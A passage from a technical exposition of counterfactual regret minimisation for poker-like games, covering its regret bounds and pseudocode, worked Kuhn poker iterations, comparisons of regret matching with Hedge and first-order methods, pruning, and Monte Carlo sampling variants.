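The first bracket is the counterfactual regret rₜ(I, a). Add up over the iterations and choose the best continuation at each I′:

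F(I) = max over a of { R_T(I, a) + Σ over I′ after (I, a) of F(I′) }

A mixture of actions cannot do better than the best single one, so it is enough to look at single actions. So far everything is exact. The theorem follows by replacing each term with its positive part and adding up the next information sets after every action, instead of only those after the best one:

F⁺(I) ≤ R⁺(I) + Σ over all next I′ of F⁺(I′)

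At the player's last decisions there is no next information set, so F⁺(I) = R⁺(I). For an earlier I, suppose that for each next information set I′, F⁺(I′) is at most the sum of R⁺ over I′ and all the player's information sets below it. The inequality then gives the same bound for I, so by induction the bound holds at the player's first information sets. The sum of F over those is the total regret Rᵢ, because the player's strategy does not affect the payoff of hands in which the player never acts. Rᵢ is therefore at most the sum of R⁺ over all the player's information sets.

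Perfect recall guarantees two things that the argument needs. First, every history in I′ came through I and action a. Otherwise the value of I′ would include hands that arrived by another route, and the values would not add up. Second, the information sets below different actions are distinct, so the player can choose the best continuation for each separately and the sum counts each information set once. Without perfect recall, both conditions can fail, and finding an equilibrium in such games is NP-hard, as Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*.

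Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Lazy-CFR*, give the exact formula that the theorem rounds up. For any fixed strategy σ* of the player, the total regret for not having played σ* is

Σ over I of πᵢ*(I) Σ over a of σ*(I, a) R_T(I, a)

where πᵢ*(I) is the player's own reach probability under σ*. So the player's own part does appear in the regret, but it belongs to the strategy used for comparison. It stays fixed over the iterations and never exceeds 1. A learner does not know in advance which σ* will turn out best, so CFR keeps the regret low everywhere.

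### The convergence bound

The remaining step is to bound R⁺(I). The regret-matching bound applies even though the payoffs at I change from one iteration to the next, so only their range matters. If the payoffs in the game span a range Δ, the values at I span at most π₋ᵢ(I)Δ. With perfect recall, π₋ᵢ(I) is a probability, so this is at most Δ. Regret matching therefore guarantees

R⁺(I) ≤ Δ√(|A|T)

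where |A| is the largest number of actions at any decision. Add up over the player's |Iᵢ| information sets and divide by T:

Rᵢ/T ≤ Δ |Iᵢ| √|A| / √T

If both players use CFR in a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, the exploitability of their average strategies is at most the larger of their two regret bounds.

### One pass through the game

In each iteration, the program walks through the game tree once, carrying reach probabilities down and expected payoffs back up. At each information set, it stores two numbers per action: the cumulative regret R(I, a) and a weight S(I, a) for the average strategy. Both start at zero.

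```
before the pass, at every information set I:
    σ(I, ·) ← regret matching on R(I, ·)

visit(h, q1, q2, qc):    # parts of the reach probability: players 1, 2, chance
    if h is a leaf:
        return Player 1's payoff
    if chance moves at h:
        return Σ over a of P(a) × visit(h·a, q1, q2, qc × P(a))

    i ← player to move;  I ← information set containing h
    for each action a:
        u[a] ← visit(h·a, same parts, but with q_i × σ(I, a))
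    u_h ← Σ over a of σ(I, a) × u[a]

    others ← product of the two parts that are not q_i
    sign   ← +1 if i = 1, −1 if i = 2
    for each action a:
        R(I, a) ← R(I, a) + others × sign × (u[a] − u_h)
        S(I, a) ← S(I, a) + q_i × σ(I, a)
    return u_h

run visit(start, 1, 1, 1) once per iteration
average strategy at I:  S(I, a) / Σ over b of S(I, b)
```

The program weights the regrets by everyone else's part of the reach probability and the average strategy by the player's own part. The walk adds to S(I, a) once for every history in I. Under perfect recall the player's own part is the same at each of these histories, so S is too large by a constant factor, which the final division removes. The program fixes all the strategies before the pass, so both players' regrets come from the same pair of strategies, as the equilibrium theorem requires.

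Each update uses only numbers from its own information set. Zinkevich and colleagues contrast this with Gordon's earlier method, Lagrangian Hedging, which minimised regret over the whole sequence-form vector at once and had to solve a quadratic programme in every iteration.

A pass takes time proportional to the number of histories and memory proportional to the number of information sets. Kuhn poker has 55 histories, counting the start and the leaves, and needs 48 stored numbers. Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, about 2,900 for every information set, so time is the tighter limit. One plain pass through limit hold'em takes as long as an ordinary best-response calculation, about ten years. Even for a much smaller game, a version of the bidding game Goofspiel with 98.3 million histories, Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues timed a pass at 110 seconds in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret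 Minimization in Extensive Games*. Zinkevich and colleagues had already shortened passes for poker by sampling the cards in each one, and Lanctot and colleagues generalised the idea to a family of methods that visit only part of the tree.

Lazy-CFR reduces computation without sampling. An information set that the opponent and the deal rarely lead to has tiny counterfactual values, so its strategy can be updated less often. Lazy-CFR updates an information set only once the probability π₋ᵢ(I), summed over the iterations since its last update, reaches 1. Zhou and colleagues prove, for trees of a regular shape, that an iteration needs to update only about √|I| of the |I| information sets, while the regret bound grows by a factor of about the square root of the tree's depth. On a version of Leduc hold'em with larger bets and over 130,000 information sets, Lazy-CFR converged more than 200 times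 as fast as CFR, measured by the number of positions visited.

### The first iterations in Kuhn poker

In the first iteration all regrets are zero, so both players choose every action with probability 1/2. Let s be 1 if Player 1 has the higher card and −1 otherwise. If Player 1 opens with a bet, Player 2 folds half the time, which gives Player 1 one chip, and calls half the time, which gives 2s. Betting is therefore worth 1/2 + s on average. If Player 1 opens with a pass, Player 2 passes half the time, which gives s, and bets half the time. Player 1 responds to the bet by folding or calling with equal probability, for an average of (−1 + 2s)/2 = s − 1/2. Passing is therefore worth s/2 + (s − 1/2)/2 = s − 1/4.

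Betting is better than passing by 3/4 of a chip, whoever has the higher card. Player 1 currently bets half the time, so betting beats the current strategy by 3/8 of a chip. Each information set contains two histories, each with a weight of 1/6 from the deal. The counterfactual regret is therefore 2 × 1/6 × 3/8 = 1/8 for betting and −1/8 for passing, whichever card player 1 holds.

| Player 1's card | Value of betting | Value of passing | Value of the decision | Regret for betting |
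|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | −1/6 | −5/12 | −7/24 | +1/8 |
| queen | +1/6 | −1/12 | +1/24 | +1/8 |
| king | +1/2 | +1/4 | +3/8 | +1/8 |

The same calculation at the other decisions gives the regrets below. The alternative action, passing or folding, always has the same regret with the opposite sign.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 opening: bet | +1/8 | +1/8 | +1/8 |
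| Player 1 facing a bet after passing: call | −1/12 | +1/12 | +1/4 |
| Player 2 after a pass: bet | +1/24 | +1/24 | +1/24 |
| Player 2 facing a bet: call | −1/12 | +1/12 | +1/4 |

We can check the decomposition theorem against these numbers. Player 2 acts only once in a hand, so the theorem's bound is exact, and Player 2's total regret equals the sum of the positive regrets, 13/24. For Player 1 the sum is 19/24, but the true regret is only 9/24, because the best reply to a uniform opponent earns 1/2 per hand and the uniform strategy earned 1/8. One best reply bets on every card and so never faces a bet after passing, but the theorem's sum still includes the regrets for that decision.

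Regret matching puts all the probability on actions with positive regret. In the second iteration, Player 1 therefore bets with every card, including the jack, and Player 2 bets with every card after a pass. Both call with a queen or king and fold a jack. Against this Player 2, betting with the jack always loses two chips, whereas passing and then folding loses one. The total regret for passing with the jack rises by 2 × 1/6 × 1 = 1/3, from −1/8 to 5/24. The total for betting stays at 1/8 = 3/24, so in the third iteration Player 1 bets the jack with probability 3/8.

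Player 1's decision after passing shows the effect of the counterfactual weight. Player 1 never reaches it in the second iteration, but Player 2 would always bet after a pass, so each history has weight 1/6 and the regret for folding a king drops by one chip. Player 2's regrets after a pass do not change in that iteration, because Player 1 never passes.

Carrying the calculation on for five iterations gives the following, with exploitability in chips per hand.

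| Iteration | Player 1 opens with a bet: jack | Player 1 opens with a bet: queen or king | Player 2 bets the jack after a pass | Exploitability, current strategies | Exploitability, average strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.458 | 0.458 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.189 |

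In equilibrium, Player 2 bets the jack one time in three, but the current strategy's probability of doing so goes from 1/2 to 1 and then to 0. It jumps because regret matching depends only on the proportions between the regret totals, however small the totals are. After one iteration, a total of 1/24 is enough to make Player 2 bluff every time. Two or three iterations later, a regret of ordinary size outweighs it and the bluffing stops. Player 2's average strategy changes more gradually, by at most 1/T at iteration T, because Player 2's own part of the reach probability is always 1 in Kuhn poker.

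The current strategies are less exploitable than the averages in iterations 3 to 5, because the averages still include the uniform start. In most variants of CFR the current strategies do not converge to an equilibrium, as *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) notes. The averages do, though not smoothly. Rawat computed their exploitability exactly:

| Iterations | Exploitability of the average strategies (chips per hand) |
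|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0233 |
| 500 | 0.0122 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 |
| 2,000 | 0.0045 |

Running 20 times as many iterations reduces exploitability by a factor of about 5, close to the 4.5 that a 1/√T rate would give. Exploitability first fell below 0.005 at iteration 930 but was back above it at iteration 1,000. Rawat attributes these oscillations to the average strategy moving along Player 1's family of equilibria.

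### How loose the bound is

For Kuhn poker, Δ = 4, and each player has six information sets with two actions at each. The bound after 2,000 iterations is 4 × 6 × √2 / √2,000 = 0.76 of a chip, about 170 times the measured exploitability. The gap is much wider in larger games. Limit hold'em has a payoff range of 48 big blinds and about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ information sets per player, so the bound guarantees 1 mbb/g only after roughly 2 × 10³⁸ iterations. The bound proves that CFR converges, but it is too loose to use for planning a computation.

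Part of the slack comes from treating the payoffs at every information set as if they could span the full range Δ. The range at I is only π₋ᵢ(I)Δ. With this in the proof, the bound on R⁺(I) shrinks to Δ√(π̄(I)|A|T), where π̄(I) is the average of π₋ᵢ(I) over the iterations, as *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (2020) states. These probabilities cannot all be large at once. Group together the information sets that follow the same sequence of the player's own actions. Only the opponent and the deal decide which of them the hand arrives at, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the square roots for a group of n information sets add up to at most √n. Lanctot and colleagues use this to replace |Iᵢ| in the bound by

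Mᵢ = Σ over the groups of √(size of the group)

Mᵢ always lies between √|Iᵢ| and |Iᵢ|. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has two groups of three information sets, so M₁ = 2√3 ≈ 3.5, and Player 2 has one group of six, so M₂ = √6 ≈ 2.4. The gap between Mᵢ and |Iᵢ| grows with the size of the deck. With 500 cards, each player has about 1,000 information sets, but M₁ ≈ 45 and M₂ ≈ 32.

Poker allows a different argument because all the betting is public. If a program sorts the possible hands into finer classes, each point in the betting has more information sets, but their probabilities under the deal still sum to 1, so their ranges still sum to Δ. The bound then contains the number of betting situations instead of the number of information sets. Zinkevich and colleagues conclude that for poker the bound does not depend on how finely the program distinguishes cards.

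Zhou and colleagues tighten the bound in another way, by keeping the player's own reach probability from their exact formula. Let ξ be the largest number of information sets that can be reached under a single plan, and let D be the depth of the tree. Plain CFR then has a cumulative regret of order √(ξD|A|T). ξ can be as large as the number of information sets but is typically close to the square root of that number. They also prove that an adversary can force a regret of order √(ξT log |A|) on any algorithm, so CFR's worst-case regret is close to the lowest possible.

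In *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* (November 2026), Soleymani, Fan and colleagues gave the sharpest known lower bound on any learner's regret. They count a player's complete plans, treating two as the same if they differ only at decisions that the player's own earlier actions rule out. If there are |V| such plans, an adversary can force any learner to have a cumulative regret of order √(T ln |V|) once T is large enough. The classic lower bound relies on actions with independent payoffs, but two plans for a game share many decisions, so the difficulty was to show that enough plans still differ.

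Hedge achieves this rate if it treats each plan as a single action. The KOMWU algorithm produces the same strategies without listing the plans, in time proportional to the size of the game. In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has 27 plans and Player 2 has 64. The guarantees on exploitability after 2,000 iterations are as follows.

| Guarantee or measurement | Exploitability after 2,000 iterations |
|---|---|
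| CFR, original bound | 0.76 |
| CFR, with Mᵢ in place of the number of information sets | 0.37 |
| CFR, with the argument for public betting | 0.25 |
| Hedge over complete plans | 0.12 |
| CFR, measured | 0.0045 |

Even the best of these guarantees is 27 times the exploitability that CFR reached, and it is for a different algorithm. Fan, Kroer and Farina (2024) remark in *On the Optimality of Dilated Entropy and Lower Bounds for Online Learning* that variants of CFR remain widely used despite their weaker guarantees because they perform better in practice.

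## Why regret matching was chosen over other learning rules

The proof that low regret at every information set gives low regret in the whole game requires only that the local rule keep its regret low whatever payoffs arrive. CFR therefore works with any regret-minimising rule. Hedge would even give it a better worst-case bound, by a factor of a little over two when there are two or three actions. Yet the strongest two-player poker programs all used regret matching or a close variant of it. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, attribute this to the rule's simplicity and lack of parameters. A third reason, which matters more as games get bigger, is that regret matching lets a program skip large parts of the game tree.

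### Payoff scale and the learning rate

Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, call a rule *scale-invariant* if multiplying every payoff by the same positive constant leaves all its strategies unchanged. Regret matching is scale-invariant because if all payoffs are multiplied by c, so are the regrets Rₜ⁺(a) and their sum Sₜ, and c cancels when the program divides one by the other. In Hedge, the weight exp(ηUₜ(a)) becomes exp(ηcUₜ(a)), which has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate η by c. A learning rate that suits a game with stakes in dollars is therefore a hundred times too large for the same game with stakes in cents.

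A programmer could set η once if a game had only one scale, but in CFR each information set has its own, because the counterfactual value includes the probability π₋ᵢ(I) that the deal and the opponent lead there. At the first decision in hold'em, the deal gives a particular pair of private cards a probability of 1/1,326. For a particular hand and board on the river, the probability is smaller by a further factor of 19,600 × 47 × 46, or about 42 million, and the opponent's betting reduces it further.

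A programmer might set Hedge's learning rate to suit the first decision over 10,000 iterations, then use it at every decision. At a river decision with two actions, one of which is better by the full range of payoffs in every iteration, Hedge would raise the better action's probability from 50% to about 50.0001% after 10,000 iterations. Regret matching would play that action all the time from the second iteration on. Hedge moves so little because regrets are weighted by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to that decision. The programmer can correct for the deal, whose probabilities are known in advance, but the opponent's probabilities change as the opponent learns. Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms*, make the same case for regret matching over optimistic mirror descent, which also needs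 a learning rate.

Regret matching does have something like a learning rate, but it sets the rate itself. Zhang and colleagues show this for regret matching+, where no total is ever negative. The current totals are then Sₜσₜ₊₁, and after the next round they become (Sₜσₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₁)⁺. Dividing by Sₜ does not change the proportions, so

σₜ₊₂ is proportional to (σₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₁/Sₜ)⁺

The new strategy is the old one moved in the direction of the latest regrets by a step of size 1/Sₜ, which gets smaller as the regrets build up. If the payoffs at some information set are a million times smaller than elsewhere, Sₜ is also a million times smaller, and the steps are a million times larger to compensate.

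This does not help when the scale changes within a run. Brown and Sandholm give the example of three actions that always pay 0, 1 and −1,000,000. Regret matching starts by playing each with equal probability, and the third action lowers the average payoff so much that the other two end the first round with regrets of 333,333 and 333,334. After that, the gap between these two grows by only 1 per round, and regret matching takes 471,407 iterations to settle fully on the best action. Hedge with η = 1 would give the best action a probability of 99% after five rounds. But with the learning rate that its worst-case bound recommends for such a wide range of payoffs, Hedge would need more than two trillion rounds. A well-tuned rule can easily beat regret matching on a known problem, but it is difficult to know the right tuning in advance at every information set.

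### The cost of an update

At an information set with three actions, regret matching adds three new regrets to the totals, then divides each positive total by the sum of the positive totals. Hedge computes an exponential for each action. *NormalHedge*, a rule from 2009, needs no tuning, gives probability zero to actions with negative regret, and has a bound that depends on the logarithm of the number of actions. In theory, it therefore has the advantages of both. But a program has to search numerically for a constant at every update to find the probabilities, which made each iteration five times slower in Brown and Sandholm's implementation.

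Methods based on gradient descent need a different extra calculation. After a step, the numbers no longer form a valid strategy, so the program has to find the nearest one that does, an operation known as *projection*. This calculation is small for a single decision but large for a whole game, because the conditions Ex = e tie every information set to the one before it. Gordon's Lagrangian Hedging needed so much computation because it had to solve this whole-game projection, which is a quadratic programme.

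Later work removed much of this disadvantage. Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019), in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*, measure the distance between two strategies as a sum of local distances, each weighted by the player's own probability of reaching that information set. With this measure, a mirror descent step on the whole game splits into one small problem per information set, which the program solves from the end of the game backwards.

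### Skipping branches of the tree

As long as some action has positive total regret, regret matching gives actions with negative total regret a probability of exactly zero, which Hedge never does. In a large game most actions are bad in most situations, so these zeros can save most of the computation in an iteration.

The easier way to save computation is to skip histories that the opponent's current strategy never reaches. If h is such a history, then π₋ᵢ(h) = 0, so everything below h adds exactly zero to the player's counterfactual regrets, and the program can leave it out of the player's update without changing the result. Brown and Sandholm, in *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games*, call this *partial pruning* and write that it can easily cut the computation in an iteration by more than 90%.

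*Regret-based pruning* also uses the zero probabilities in the player's own strategy. This needs a careful argument, because CFR normally keeps updating the regrets below an action that the player avoids.

Suppose action a at information set I has a total regret of −1,000, some other action there has a positive total, and the payoffs span a range of 1. The regret for a can rise by at most 1 per iteration, so it cannot become positive in the next 1,000 iterations, and regret matching will not play a during that time. Whatever the player would have done after a has no effect on the rest of the game:

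- The opponent's regrets for positions after a carry the player's own reach probability as a weight, and this is zero.
- The value v(I) is an average over the actions at I, in which a has zero weight. The values of the player's earlier decisions depend on the branch only through v(I), so they do not change either.
- The regret for a itself does depend on the branch, but it stays at or below zero and so does not affect the strategy at I.

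The program can therefore skip the branch for 1,000 iterations and choose the player's strategy for those iterations afterwards. It uses the best response to the opponent's average strategy over the skipped iterations, which takes one traversal of the branch instead of 1,000. Payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so this best response earns at least as much in total against the 1,000 separate strategies as any other fixed strategy for the branch. The player then has no positive regret in the branch over the whole period, and CFR's regret bound still holds.

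In practice, the program can often skip a branch for longer. The regret for action a grows slowly if the opponent and the deal rarely lead to information set I. While skipping the branch, the program adds up π₋ᵢ(I) times the highest payoff available after a. This sum is the most that a could have earned in that time. The program returns to the branch when the sum plus the earlier earnings from a could exceed the total value of I.

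Brown and Sandholm compared regret-based pruning with CFR using partial pruning alone. Measured by the number of positions visited, regret-based pruning converged more than 8 times as fast in Leduc hold'em and 12 times as fast in a larger version with five bet sizes. The gain came partly from shorter iterations and partly from the use of best responses, which leave less regret than ordinary CFR updates would. They note that the method would not help in a game where every action belongs to the equilibrium, however large the game. Brown and Sandholm (2017) proved that, with a later form of pruning, CFR eventually skips every action that is not part of a best response to some equilibrium. This also reduced memory use by a factor of seven in their experiments.

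In *Dynamic Thresholding and Pruning for Regret Minimization*, Brown, Kroer and Sandholm (2017) call the ability to prune "a primary reason" for the popularity of CFR with regret matching, despite its relatively poor convergence bound. They extended pruning to Hedge and the excessive gap technique by setting a threshold in every iteration and giving probability zero to any action whose probability is below it. They proved that this increases the number of iterations in Hedge's bound by only a constant factor, and their experiments showed large improvements for both algorithms.

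### Hedge inside CFR

In the experiments of Brown, Kroer and Sandholm, Hedge did better than regret matching inside CFR in small games and worse in large ones. In 2018, Brown and Sandholm tried NormalHedge on four no-limit hold'em endgames taken from the play of Libratus, the program that beat four professionals in 2017. Each player could lose up to $20,000. Two endgames began with about $4,000 to $5,000 in the pot. The other two began with only $500, so a reckless bet was an enormous mistake.

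After the same number of iterations, NormalHedge had lower exploitability than regret matching in the two endgames with small pots and higher exploitability in the two with large pots. This fits the example with the payoff of −1,000,000, in which regret matching recovers slowly from a huge early mistake. These results come from a variant of CFR that discounts old regrets. In another variant, which weights iterations linearly, NormalHedge did worse in all four endgames. Each NormalHedge iteration also took five times as long, so it was slower overall even in the small-pot endgames.

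### First-order methods

The *excessive gap technique*, which Yurii Nesterov published in 2005, treats the whole game as one optimisation problem over the vectors x and y. An exact best response can jump from one action to another when the opponent's strategy changes slightly, so the technique adds a penalty that makes each player's best response change smoothly, then reduces the penalty step by step. Its error after T iterations is guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/T, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many iterations, compared with a hundred times as many under the bound for CFR.

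In *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique*, Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018) tested this technique against CFR on two river endgames from Libratus, with 176 million and 54 million leaves. They tuned the starting penalty by hand, and in an "aggressive" version they reduced it as fast as the theory allowed. They aimed for the two players' possible gains from deviating to total at most 1 mbb/g, which is an exploitability of 0.5 mbb/g when averaged over the two seats. Most of the running time went on *gradient computations*, each of which multiplies the payoff matrix A by one player's strategy. The approximate figures for the smaller endgame follow.

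| Algorithm | Iterations | Gradient computations per iteration | Gradient computations in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR+ | 400 | 2 | 800 |
| Excessive gap, aggressive | 400 | 4, plus retries | 1,800 |
| CFR with regret matching | 3,000 | 2 | 6,000 |
| Excessive gap, ordinary steps | 3,000 | 3 | 9,000 |

The aggressive version beat plain regret matching by a factor of more than three and came within about a factor of two of CFR+. This was the first time a method of this kind outperformed any form of CFR on a game that people play. CFR+ also began to slow towards the end of the run on this endgame, so Kroer and colleagues suggest the excessive gap technique when very high precision is needed. However, the comparison did not include pruning, and it depended on hand-tuning.

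Farina and colleagues tested optimistic methods, which use the latest payoffs to forecast the next ones and also have a 1/T guarantee. Regret matching has predictive variants built on the same idea. In a game with two actions per player and in Kuhn poker, the latest strategies of the optimistic methods came up to 12 orders of magnitude closer to equilibrium than the averages from CFR and CFR+. In a version of Leduc hold'em with ten cards and 390 decision points per player, CFR+ came closer to equilibrium, although the best optimistic method had lower total regret. This can happen because CFR+ gives later strategies more weight in its average, and the equality between total regret and distance from equilibrium applies to the plain average.

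The step sizes in these tests were 0.1 for the small game, 2 for Kuhn poker and 200 for Leduc hold'em. The payoff ranges of these games were 6, 4 and 14, so no one could have chosen the step sizes from the range alone.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether regret matching has any special quality beyond scale invariance. They built a version of optimistic gradient descent that sets its step size from its past forecast errors, which makes it scale-invariant, and ran it separately at every information set, as CFR does. In six benchmark games, including Kuhn poker, Leduc hold'em, liar's dice and a small version of Battleship, it performed about as well as the best regret-matching variants, and no algorithm was best in every game. They concluded that local scale invariance explains most of regret matching's strength, as Chakrabarti and colleagues had suggested in 2024. However, all six games are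 far smaller than Texas hold'em. The comparison also counted gradient computations rather than running time, and the new method's projection makes its iterations slower than those of the usual regret-matching variants.

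## Sampling the game tree with Monte Carlo methods

Pruning shortens a pass through the game, but the program must still cover every deal of the cards. *Monte Carlo CFR* (MCCFR) visits only a random part of the tree in each iteration and scales up the sampled values so that its regret estimates are right on average. Each iteration is less accurate but takes far less computation. Lanctot and colleagues introduced the method in 2009. Libratus computed its overall strategy with a variant of MCCFR, as did Pluribus, a later program for six-player poker.

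### An estimate that is right on average

The counterfactual value of an action a at information set I is a sum over the leaves below it. Leaf z contributes

c(z) = π₋ᵢ(z) × πᵢ(a→z) × u(z)

where π₋ᵢ(z) is everyone else's part of the reach probability all the way to the leaf, πᵢ(a→z) is the probability of the player's own choices after a, and u(z) is the payoff.

The programmer divides the leaves into blocks Q₁, …, Q_r, which may overlap but must together contain every leaf. In each iteration the program draws one block, choosing Qⱼ with probability qⱼ > 0, and ignores all other leaves. Let q(z) be the total probability of the blocks that contain z. The estimated value is

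ṽ(I, a) = Σ over leaves z below (I, a) in the drawn block of c(z) / q(z)

A leaf that the program visits once in a hundred iterations therefore counts a hundred times over when it does appear. Averaging over the draw gives

E[ṽ(I, a)] = Σⱼ qⱼ Σ over z in Qⱼ of c(z)/q(z) = Σ over z of (c(z)/q(z)) × (Σ over blocks containing z of qⱼ) = Σ over z of c(z) = v(I, a)

The second step swaps the order of the sums, and the third uses the definition of q(z). A regret is a difference of such values, so its estimate is also correct on average. The proof treats the strategies as fixed, so the program must fix the iteration's strategies before it draws the block. If a single block contains every leaf, the method is ordinary CFR.

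### What to draw and what to cover in full

In *chance sampling*, the program draws all the cards and covers every betting sequence for that deal. The probability of drawing those cards is q(z), which cancels the same factor in π₋ᵢ(z).

*External sampling* updates one player at a time. It samples the cards and the opponent's actions but tries all of the updating player's actions. Because q(z) equals π₋ᵢ(z), the two cancel, and each visited leaf contributes only πᵢ(a→z) u(z). If the players make about equally many decisions, an iteration visits on the order of the square root of the number of histories.

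*Outcome sampling* draws the cards and both players' actions, and plays out a single hand. It uses a separate sampling strategy that gives every action some probability, because a leaf with q(z) = 0 would never be counted. If the opponent's actions come from the opponent's real strategy, their probabilities cancel, and the player can learn from actual play without knowing that strategy.

*Public chance sampling*, which Johanson and co-authors introduced in 2012, samples only the public cards and covers all private hands at once. *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Schmid, Burch and colleagues, 2018) traces the technique to a fast best-response calculation from 2011. The program passes a reach probability for each private hand down the betting tree and a value for each hand back up. On the river, each player can hold any of 1,081 hands, which makes over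 a million pairs. If the program sorts the hands by strength, it can evaluate a showdown with running totals, in time proportional to the number of hands. The estimate equals the chance-sampling estimate averaged over the private cards, so its variance is never higher.

| Scheme | Random | Complete | Histories visited in Kuhn poker (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance sampling | all cards | both players' actions | 10 |
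| Public chance sampling | public cards | private cards, both players' actions | 55 (no public cards) |
| External sampling | all cards, opponent's actions | updating player's actions | 5 to 8 per player |
| Outcome sampling | everything | nothing | 4 or 5 |

Sampling also makes the average strategy harder to compute, because the program does not visit every information set in every iteration. It can divide each contribution by the probability of the visit, which is right on average but noisy. Lanctot and colleagues describe a shortcut that, at each visit, weights the current strategy by the number of iterations since the previous visit. This does not give exactly the correct average, but it works well in practice.

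### One sampled update in Kuhn poker

In the first iteration, both players choose every action with probability 1/2, and Player 1's exact regret for opening with a bet when holding the queen is 1/8. Suppose external sampling deals the queen to Player 1 and the king to Player 2, and samples Player 2's actions as calling a bet and betting after a pass. If Player 1 bets, the payoff is −2. If Player 1 passes, calling Player 2's bet gives −2 and folding gives −1, so passing is worth −1.5 on average. The opening decision is therefore worth −1.75 on average, so the estimated regret is −0.25 for betting and +0.25 for passing.

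This estimate has the wrong sign, but the other possible draws make up for it. These are the estimated regrets for betting the queen:

| Player 2's card | calls a bet, bets after a pass | calls, passes | folds, bets | folds, passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| king | −0.25 | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |

The eight entries add up to 3, and each has a probability of 1/24. In the remaining cases Player 1 does not hold the queen and the estimate is zero, so the average is 3/24 = 1/8, as it should be.

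Outcome sampling might follow one path through the same deal: Player 1 passes, Player 2 bets, and Player 1 calls and loses two chips. With uniform sampling, the path has a probability of 1/6 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/48. The deal and Player 2's bet together have a probability of 1/12, and Player 1 calls half the time, so the estimated value of passing is (1/12 × 1/2 × −2) ÷ 1/48 = −4. The program did not visit any leaf where Player 1 bets first, so the estimate for betting is 0. The average of the two estimates is −2, so the estimated regret is +2 for betting and −2 for passing.

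The estimated regret for betting has a variance of 0.14 under external sampling and 0.69 under outcome sampling. Even under external sampling, the standard deviation is 3/8, three times the regret itself.

### Why regret matching tolerates the noise

Regret matching's bound holds for any payoffs within a fixed range, including the estimates ṽ(I, a). The program computes its strategy from the estimated total regrets, so the estimated regrets are still exactly at right angles to the vector of positive totals. If the estimated payoffs span at most Δ̃, the estimated total regret is at most Δ̃√(|A|T).

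The true total regret may differ from the estimate. The error in each iteration is zero on average, whatever happened before, so errors from different iterations are uncorrelated and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each error has a variance of at most V, the sum over T iterations is typically no larger than about √(VT). Average regret therefore still shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A systematic error would be much worse, because its sum would grow in proportion to T.

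In the Kuhn example, if both players kept playing uniformly for 900 iterations of external sampling, the estimated total for betting the queen would average 112.5 with a standard deviation of about 11, so its sign would almost never be wrong.

Schmid and colleagues quote a bound from Gibson and co-authors that shows the cost of the noise. With probability at least 1 − p, average regret is at most

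(Δ̃ + √(V/p)) × |Iᵢ||A| / √T

where V is now the largest variance at any information set. When the second term dominates, the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the variance.

### Guarantees with high probability

For external sampling, Lanctot and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − p, average regret is at most

(1 + √(2/p)) × ΔMᵢ√|A| / √T

This is CFR's bound with Mᵢ in place of the number of information sets, multiplied by a constant. For outcome sampling, the bound has an additional factor of 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any leaf that the opponent and chance can reach. With uniform sampling, 1/δ is 48 in Kuhn poker and grows exponentially with the length of the game.

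The factor √(2/p) comes from Markov's inequality, which is crude. In 2020, Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, in *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, replaced it with a bound for sums of errors that are limited in size and average zero given the past. Their result covers any regret-minimising rule combined with any unbiased estimate. Against a strategy fixed in advance, the true cumulative regret exceeds the estimated one by at most

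(Δ + Δ̃) √(2T ln(1/p))

with probability at least 1 − p, where Δ̃ now limits how far apart the estimated payoffs of any two whole strategies can be. For chance and external sampling, Δ̃ = Δ.

The best plan in hindsight depends on the random draws, so it is not fixed in advance. Farina and colleagues do not address this when they turn the inequality into a bound on distance from equilibrium. Allowing each of a player's |V| complete plans a failure probability of p/|V| closes the gap and changes ln(1/p) to ln(|V|/p). The resulting increase in the bound is at most about 1.7 times CFR's own bound, since the number of plans is at most |A| to the power |Iᵢ|. For Player 1 in Kuhn poker, who has 27 plans, the bounds on cumulative regret under external sampling are as follows, in multiples of Δ√T.

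| Probability of failure | CFR without sampling | Lanctot and colleagues | Farina and colleagues, covering all plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9 | 74 | 12.9 |
| 1 in a million | 4.9 | about 6,900 | 16.6 |

For outcome sampling, Farina and colleagues draw the cards and the opponent's actions from their real probabilities. Δ̃ then grows only as the player's own sampled actions become less likely, and under uniform sampling in Kuhn poker it is 4Δ. They also show that if a player has n action sequences, some sampling strategy reaches each of them with probability at least 1/n. With that strategy, Δ̃ is at most nΔ, however long the game is.

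### When sampling beats full passes

Every version of the method has the same 1/√T rate, so sampling reduces total computation only if its faster iterations make up for the larger number of them. Lanctot and colleagues tested this on four games. One-card poker is a version of Kuhn poker with 500 cards. In Goofspiel, the players bid secretly for cards worth points and learn only the result of each bid. Latent tic-tac-toe hides each move until the opponent has made the next one. In Princess and Monster, a pursuer and an evader move around a three-by-three grid without seeing each other.

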